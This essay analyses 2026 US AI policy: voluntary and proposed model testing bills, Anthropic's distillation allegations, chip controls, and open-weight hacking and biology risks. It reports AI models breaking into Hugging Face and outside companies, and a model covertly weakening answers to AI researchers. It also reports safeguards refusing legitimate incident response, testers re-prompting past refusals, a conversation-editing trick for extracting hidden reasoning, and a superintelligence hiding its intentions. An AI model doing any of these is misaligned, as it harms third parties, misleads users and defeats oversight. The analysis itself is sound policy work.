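An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. The order would delay a developer that took part by a month at most.

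The White House's August framework, which explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, was voluntary too. Its wording leaves room for restrictions before release, but the framework creates none. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An unnamed source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, which China does not care about. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, thought it might even give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

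Proposals in Congress were also mild at first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a voluntary federal testing programme in the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that in July the two introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers.

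By September the proposals were tougher. A draft from Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The same month, Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas, and that the law should require every AI company to have them.

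Schiff then introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had announced the outline of a rival bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act. The table follows the comparison of the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and adds the two White House schemes and Anthropic's leaked draft.

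| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Signed | Testers, if the developer volunteers the model | Nothing, because the testing is voluntary |
| White House framework of August | Finished but unpublished | Government, if the developer volunteers a closed model | Nothing, because the review is voluntary |
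| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | A refusal of approval |
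| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

None of the three congressional bills compared here singles out open weights, but the MONITOR Act comes closest to the rule critics feared in July because it would create a licensing system. Approval in advance makes sense for open weights, since officials can do little about a model after its release. But an official who approves an open model will be blamed if someone uses it in an attack, and cannot reverse the decision, whereas a closed model's developer could later withdraw it. Officials would therefore probably be more reluctant to approve open models than closed ones, even under identical rules.

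According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law. If they are right, the summer's voluntary reviews already worked much like approvals, at least for companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House.

The effect of the SAFE AI Act would depend almost entirely on the standards the government wrote. They could require testers to judge a model with its safeguards removed, or give credit for resistance to tampering. These choices would matter more to open developers than the power to block. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed models long before the first compulsory test.

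## Whether curbs on distillation and chips serve safety or market share

Besides safety tests for finished models, Amodei asked in July 2026 for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and tighter controls on chips. These two measures take effect while a developer is still building a model, so they could reduce the supply of Chinese open-weight models without any rule about releasing weights. Anthropic defends both on security grounds, but they would also hold back its strongest low-priced competitors.

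### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a developer sends it a large number of prompts and saves the answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. After enough examples, the student answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

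Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide its own model's trial-and-error training. It said DeepSeek had also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which teaches a model more than the answer alone.

Distillation is cheap because the teacher model's developer has already paid to find out what good answers look like, often by hiring experts and running many failed attempts. The student model must already be fairly capable, so distillation doesn't replace the first stage of training. Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be about 58 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier model Kimi K2 on about 270 times as many. Even at Claude Fable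 5's list price of $50 per million tokens, the answers would cost less than $3 million.

Anthropic has measured how much another model can gain from training on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Without the score of a model trained on neither, these figures don't show how much Claude contributed overall, but the gap between them explains why Anthropic guards the full reasoning so closely.

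In distillation, a student model learns mainly what the distiller asks the teacher model about, and only if the teacher will answer. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. One possible reason for the weakness at hacking is that a teacher trained to refuse attack requests supplies few examples of attacks. But distillation is unlikely to leave out hacking skill entirely. Piyush Sharma, who runs the AI security company Tuskira, argued in CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that when a model has learned to reason through software weaknesses, copying its behaviour copies that skill too.

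### What Anthropic alleges

Many legitimate customers save Claude's answers or send it thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own. The company becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

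Anthropic's accusations of distillation grew over the year. In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, The Standard reported. In September it raised its figures for Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. By then it was accusing seven laboratories based in China, The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

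| Published or sent | Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three developers named in February |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | No separate figure |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
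| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they cannot be added together. The June figures show why Anthropic has trouble catching distillers early. They average about 26 exchanges a day per account over 45 days, no more than a busy programmer might send.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with "high confidence" through IP addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure the accounts used. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

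The evidence is detailed, but Anthropic holds nearly all of it, and outsiders can't check the attributions. The company also wrote that the rapid progress of these laboratories depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. That is believable for a developer that collected 13 million exchanges, but much less so for DeepSeek, which collected 150,000.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to The Standard's request for comment. The Chinese government answered in July on behalf of the industry. The Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the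 ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries' companies distil widely.

### Whether Kimi K3 drew on Fable 5

Kratsios, the White House science official, wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not answer the site's request for comment. According to Axios, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems.

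The timing is the main reason to doubt that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. Masnick wrote in Techdirt that several people he had spoken to did not see how Moonshot could have done it, because Fable 5 was so new and had been switched off for part of its short life. The Commerce Ministry also pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases. Moonshot had access for a short period before the interruption, and then for about two weeks between Anthropic switching Fable back on and the release of Kimi K3.

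Two weeks is far too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. It could be enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, especially if Moonshot already had the accounts and software in place. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests how fast a prepared distiller can move. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also disclosed that one distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but the report's overview does not name the developer.

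Moonshot may well have used some of Fable's answers, but the public evidence doesn't establish it, and Fable cannot account for most of what Kimi K3 can do. Older Claude models are a likelier influence, if Anthropic's February figures for Moonshot are right. Moonshot also credits its own engineering, saying K3's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing power. A model can benefit from both distillation and real innovation, so officials who want to sanction Moonshot would have to say how much distillation makes a model stolen.

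### Masnick's objection and Amodei's answer

Masnick objects that tests would catch a dangerous ability however a model acquired it, and that a crackdown on distillation "only serves to kneecap cheaper competition". This holds for any developer that has to take the test. But American law cannot make Moonshot take one, and the Chinese army would be unlikely to submit a secret model for testing. Slowing such developers down is one of the few options the United States has, so a crackdown could serve a security purpose that testing cannot. Amodei's answer shows that protecting Anthropic is not the only possible reason for a crackdown.

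It is less clear that a crackdown on distillation would do much about Amodei's greatest fear, that China will build *more powerful* AI than the United States. He concedes in his July post on Anthropic's website that distillation cannot bring Chinese models level with American ones, so by his own account it cannot produce that outcome on its own. He could reply that a lead of a few months is too small, because China might overtake the United States by other means and the Americans would have no room to slow down for safety. This is a reasonable argument, but he does not make it in the post or estimate how many months a crackdown would add to the lead.

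His answer also assumes that the distillers act for the Chinese state. The closest thing to evidence in Anthropic's February report is that DeepSeek used Claude to write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors. Every Chinese AI company must obey censorship rules, so this doesn't show that the state ordered or paid for the distillation. But Amodei doesn't need to prove that it did, because the Chinese army can download Kimi K3 like anyone else, whoever paid for it.

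Anthropic has another safety argument, which Amodei left out of his July post. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, says distillers build models close to the frontier but release them without comparable safeguards. It says the Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Missing safeguards matter less for open-weight models, since users can remove safeguards anyway. The spread of hacking ability is a better reason for concern, because distillation would put a dangerous skill into a model that no American authority could test before release.

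#### The commercial stake

Anthropic would profit from a crackdown even if every security argument for it were sound. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the Alibaba campaign targeted Claude's most commercially valuable skills, software engineering and agentic reasoning (the ability to carry out long tasks independently). In Osmonbekov's (2026) *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said that distillation could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits, and that he expected the doubts to outweigh the benefit.

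Anthropic also said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic to stop distillers, reportedly giving up a meaningful amount of revenue. This shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but it is little evidence of why, because a company would refuse these customers whether it was worried about the Chinese army or about losing its lead.

Anthropic's defences against distillation weaken the case for government action. The company said in October that early evidence showed they had cut the amount of data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Among other measures, it stopped new customers from editing Claude's side of a conversation, a trick for extracting hidden reasoning, and began charging for requests that its filters block. Zhou reports that David Sacks suggested such technical defences could reduce the need for government intervention. Anthropic replies that one company's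 defences are not enough, because distillers will move to whichever American model has the weakest protection. But other laboratories could adopt the same methods without a new law, and they have commercial reasons to do so.

### If distillation counts as theft

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Opening thousands of accounts under false names is a kind of fraud, but training a model on Claude's answers is harder to call theft. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, which generally excludes text that Claude writes by itself, so Anthropic would have to rely on claims of breach of contract, fraud or perhaps trade secret theft.

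Export law did not cover the conduct either. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Osmonbekov that sending queries to a model "is not exporting the model". He mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to the use of sensitive technology through a cloud service. The officials and companies calling distillation theft were therefore asking for new rules more than enforcement of existing ones, and the effect of those rules would depend largely on how broadly Congress wrote them.

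A rule against models that contain distilled material would be much more dangerous to independent developers than a rule against false accounts, which would not affect them. Almost no developer could prove that its model contains no distilled material. The internet is full of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and a developer that trains on public web pages will pick up some of it without prompting either model. Developers also build on each other's published models and datasets. If a startup in Texas fine-tunes an open model whose makers once used a dataset of Claude's answers, its own model might break the rule without the startup knowing.

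The Senate's defence bill shows how this could happen, though with the nationalities reversed. Zhou notes that its restrictions on Chinese models also cover models distilled from them. The Pentagon could therefore be barred from using an American open-weight model trained largely on Kimi's answers, even if the developer had paid for every answer and Moonshot had no objection. A similar rule about material distilled from Claude, applied to all sales, would restrict many open models that owe little to Anthropic.

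#### What the July letter says about distillation

The July letter's signatories tried to prevent this kind of overreach. In the version on Nvidia's site, they ask for targeted legal and commercial frameworks only against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", "rather than sweeping restrictions" on useful techniques.

Amodei says he agrees, but he applies the frameworks to "concerns about distillation" in general rather than to unlawful extraction specifically, and he leaves out the warning against sweeping restrictions. The two positions still overlap on companies that use fraud to get access, but they differ on a paying customer who openly trains a competing model on Claude's answers. The signatories would probably call that learning from existing technology if it broke no law, but Anthropic forbids it.

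### Anthropic's limits on its own customers

Anthropic's commercial terms have for years prohibited customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing AI models. The prohibition applies to American university spin-offs as well as Chinese laboratories, so Amodei's argument about authoritarian states cannot justify all of it. It is an ordinary commercial restriction, and OpenAI signed the July letter despite having a similar one.

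In June 2026, Anthropic went beyond contractual restrictions by limiting Fable 5's help with developing other language models. At first, when the system detected that a user was doing this kind of research, it weakened its answers without telling them. The American Conservative recounts that AI researchers discovered the covert throttling and that Anthropic responded by making it visible. The company kept the limits in place. Open-model researchers objected that Anthropic had benefited from research that others published freely and was now keeping its best tool from potential competitors.

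Anthropic defended the limits by arguing that it could be dangerous to let others use the model to accelerate AI development. This is at least consistent with its June framework, which would require developers to test for four dangers, including automated AI research. But under that framework outsiders would check Anthropic's judgement, whereas with Fable the company alone decided which research to hinder, and its decision also hindered its competitors. The secrecy was worse than the limits, because researchers who unknowingly received weakened answers could have drawn false conclusions about the model or their own work.

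Critics also accuse Anthropic of inconsistency over copyright. Masnick calls its complaints about theft "rich", because the company trained its models on other people's writing and kept a library of pirated books, over which it paid authors a $1.5 billion settlement. The comparison is partly fair. In the authors' case, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but downloading pirated copies was not. If the same reasoning applies to distillation, Anthropic can object to the use of false accounts, as the authors could to the pirated copies, but has a weak complaint about training on its models' outputs.

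### The argument for chip controls

Amodei's case for restricting chips is older than his case against distillation. He made it in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek had led many people to conclude that American export controls had failed. He replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year as developers find more efficient methods, and that DeepSeek's model was roughly in line with that trend. He argued that companies spend the savings, and more, on training better models, so the total demand for chips keeps growing.

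Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he thought, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. He accepted DeepSeek's account of its training methods and took no position on reports that it had distilled Western models.

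By July 2026 distillation had become part of the argument over chip controls. Anthropic had written in February that people mistook Chinese laboratories' fast progress for proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress came from distilling American models. It added that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well as direct training. Kratsios's accusations against Moonshot fitted this account. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The Commerce Department was investigating.

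If those claims are right, Kimi K3 is evidence that the controls had gaps, but it is little evidence of what China could do under controls that worked. But the theory risks becoming impossible to refute, because its supporters can attribute every Chinese success to smuggling or copying and every Chinese failure to the controls. A fairer test is how well Chinese labs do once the government closes the gaps.

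Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has argued for years that the controls backfire. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called them a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He wants the world's developers, including China's, to build on American hardware. In July 2026 he told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. Nvidia loses sales whenever the controls tighten, so its forecast deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. Both forecasts could be right, since controls could slow Chinese AI for several years and leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward.

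### The first results of tighter controls

On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported what people familiar with two leading Chinese developers expected.

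Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, one of the sources said. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the industry's position similarly.

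These are anonymous forecasts, and companies under pressure find other methods. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Still, the reports are the best evidence so far that the measures Amodei supports slow Chinese developers, as he said they would. They also support the critics' charge about the measures' effect on open-weight AI, because Z.ai and Moonshot publish some of the strongest open-weight models. An American startup that relies on such models will wait longer for the next one, even though no rule forbids their use.

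American AI companies may also gain from cheaper computing power. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. One month's prices are weak evidence of a trend, but a company that rents as much computing power as Anthropic would benefit if they kept falling.

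The slowdown may also fall unevenly within China. Amodei most fears a secret model built for the army and the security services. If chips become scarce, the Chinese government can supply those users first and leave companies such as Moonshot with the rest. Controls would then reduce the number of published models well before they stopped a military one. Amodei could correctly answer that a smaller total supply still limits the largest model anyone in China can train. But the public would see the loss of open-weight models at once, while any gain in security would be hard to observe from outside the Chinese government.

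## Whether open weights help defenders or attackers more

Amodei disagreed with the July letter mainly about security. The signatories claim that open weights give defenders models comparable to the attackers' and that openness makes AI itself safer. In the version on Nvidia's site, they argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many teams can examine a published model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

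Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases, but his only example is from biology. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an argument about computer security also holds for viruses that infect people.

### Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer

Outsiders learn things from published weights that they could not learn otherwise. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists safety research among the benefits of open models and says that some of the institute's own work needs access to weights.

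The letter is also right that closed developers miss problems. After OpenAI admitted in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which one of its models had compromised an outside company, according to *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, a blog post by the security firm PromptArmor.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker for repairs. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. A flaw in a model's safeguards mostly puts other people at risk, so someone who wants help with an attack will keep the old version, and the developer can't make them update. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, writes that researchers have shown that an attacker with a model's weights can always find some way past its trained safeguards.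 Outside scrutiny can therefore improve the next model and protect honest users of the current one, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse of copies already in circulation.

### Why biology may differ from computer security

In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A defender who finds one first can fix it and copy the fix to every machine at almost no cost. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour or so. He expects AI to write much more secure code and to prove mathematically that some programs are safe, which would leave attackers with fewer flaws to find. This is optimistic, since many organisations are slow to install updates and some old equipment never gets any, but it is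 at least possible for defenders to get ahead.

Amodei worries that defenders could not keep up in biology, because a weapon might be quick to prepare while the defence, he writes on Anthropic's website, is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". A vaccine needs a design, human trials, factories and a way to reach billions of people, and AI mainly speeds up the design. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

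Biology also has far fewer defenders than computing, though Amodei does not mention this. Every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, so wide access to a good model could help millions of them. The institutions that develop vaccines or track outbreaks are few enough that a closed developer could check each one and give it special access. Publishing the weights would therefore help defenders less in biology than in computing.

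Amodei's comparison leaves out other defences. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health authorities can catch an outbreak early. The attacker also has to succeed in a laboratory, where a model can give only advice. His argument depends on how much that advice helps, which researchers have begun to measure.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Advocates of open models most often cite the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. A monitoring system that used a language model flagged the attack. To reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, the security team first tried leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

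*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own servers, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials were sent outside the company. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

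Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves but saying the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

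The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders when they most need the models' help. It is very little evidence about whether open weights help attackers, because the attackers were closed models, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed.

Hugging Face's investigation also supports the letter's first claim, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', less than it seems to. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, was considerably weaker at hacking than the models under investigation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its hacking ability about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Reading the record of an attack is presumably easier than carrying one out. If the law had kept only the most dangerous new models closed, Hugging Face could probably still have done the same investigation.

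An attacker would also value what the defenders valued in GLM-5.2, its willingness to carry out requests without refusing. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building a working attack on a known software flaw, and it never refused.

### What trusted access would change

Closed developers can reduce this problem with trusted-access schemes, which relax safeguards for customers whose identity has been checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the breach. Anthropic has a verification programme for security work, and its Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its best hacking models. If Hugging Face had enrolled in a suitable scheme before the breach, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

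The schemes had gaps in July. PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's verification programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that security teams reported blocked requests even on the models it covered. Anthropic also required Fable 5 users to let it log their exchanges and have its staff review them. A company responding to a breach may not want to send its customers' data on those terms. PromptArmor sells security services and has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but Anthropic's customers can check the terms.

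An access scheme also helps only those who have joined it. Brockman advises organisations to apply for access and practise using it before an attack, which a large company can do more easily than a small charity. No scheme helps if the developer has to switch the model off. Defenders would still have reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, though an older one may be good enough.

### How good open-weight models are at hacking

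The best public evidence comes from British and American government tests. UK AISI compared models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as one from five months earlier. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the DeepSeek model for the same money. Safeguards did little to stop the testers, who simply asked again when the DeepSeek model refused a task.

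A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The results in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI (2026), which tested Kimi K3 together. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
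| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models, but it did succeed once in attacking a simulated company network. The two institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be much harder to break into. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so on 20 flaws, on average.

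Irregular, a private testing company, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but had no confirmed success on the hardest set of problems.

These tests measure ability, and there is much less evidence about actual misuse. The best-documented AI attacks of 2025 and 2026 involved closed models, including the spying campaign that used Claude. The lack of known attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a closed developer can see misuse on its own servers and report it, while nobody monitors a private copy of GLM-5.2. The type of model can also be hard to identify. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether the model that attacked it was open-weight or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed.

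### How much AI helps with biology

In August 2025, OpenAI tested the worst-case risks of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by training it to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The resulting model was still less capable in these areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This supported releasing gpt-oss, but open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

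The largest public laboratory experiment found that the closed models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

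People with AI did tend to get further through the individual steps. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had a more worrying result for work done on a computer. Beginners worked on biosecurity problems for up to 13 hours, and those with access to several models did substantially better than those without. The two studies are compatible, because laboratory work requires practical skill as well as knowledge. Practical skill was still a barrier in 2025, but a growing number of people could get the necessary knowledge.

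Neither experiment tested the open-weight models of 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than those in the laboratory trial. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

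*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, warns that methods for testing such dangers are still immature and that testers often disclose little about how they work. Both problems make it harder for testing to settle the argument, as Amodei hopes it will. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the disagreement is about whether that help outweighs the benefit to defenders of wide access, which no test described here measures.

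### Anthropic's argument of June 2026

Anthropic's critics see a contradiction between its position on open weights and its objections to the June order that made it switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days after the shutdown, about 100 security experts, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, published a letter supporting Anthropic, which said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web points out that supporters of open weights make nearly the same argument against banning Chinese models.

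The government lifted the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable four days later. Kahn writes that by then customers had learned it could be unwise to rely on American closed models for anything essential, and that more American businesses were talking about open ones. Z.ai had used the shutdown to advertise GLM-5.2.

The argument about defenders does apply to a ban on using models that are already public. Such a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, while criminals would still have had it. Amodei opposes that kind of ban, so he is consistent on this point.

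It carries over less well to the decision to publish a dangerous model. Anthropic could strengthen Fable's safeguards and then restore defenders' access, which the developer of a published model could not do. Anthropic had also argued that the capability was already available elsewhere. But one of the alternatives it named, GPT-5.5, is a closed model that OpenAI can monitor, so its availability does not show that publishing the weights of an equally capable model would add no danger. The existence of an equally capable open-weight model would show that.

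A better criticism is that Anthropic did not serve defenders as well as the June argument implied. Fable came back on 30 June, and within about two weeks it refused to help Hugging Face investigate a real attack.

### Acting before or after the first disaster

Some people accept that open weights will become dangerous but do not want to restrict them yet. Scott Alexander made this case in Astral Codex Ten in August. He doubts that open-weight AI can last, but thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and fail. He argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react to them quickly, so early action is worthwhile only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks this applies to a superintelligent AI seizing power, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He does not think it applies to hacking, because he expects the government to step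 in after criminals had done some billions of dollars of damage.

Alexander finds bioterrorism harder to dismiss, but notes that most attackers have been incompetent. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would make the government panic. He considers the main objection, that attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that the danger could go from small to enormous before anyone tries. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone would alarm people.

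A ban would leave every model already published in circulation, so Alexander's plan works only if the last models published before it are still fairly harmless. Nobody can be sure of that in advance, and a warning that comes from hacking would not show how far the same models have advanced in biology. A warning also might not lead to a ban. Many people took the Hugging Face breach, which was a warning of sorts, as a reason for more openness.

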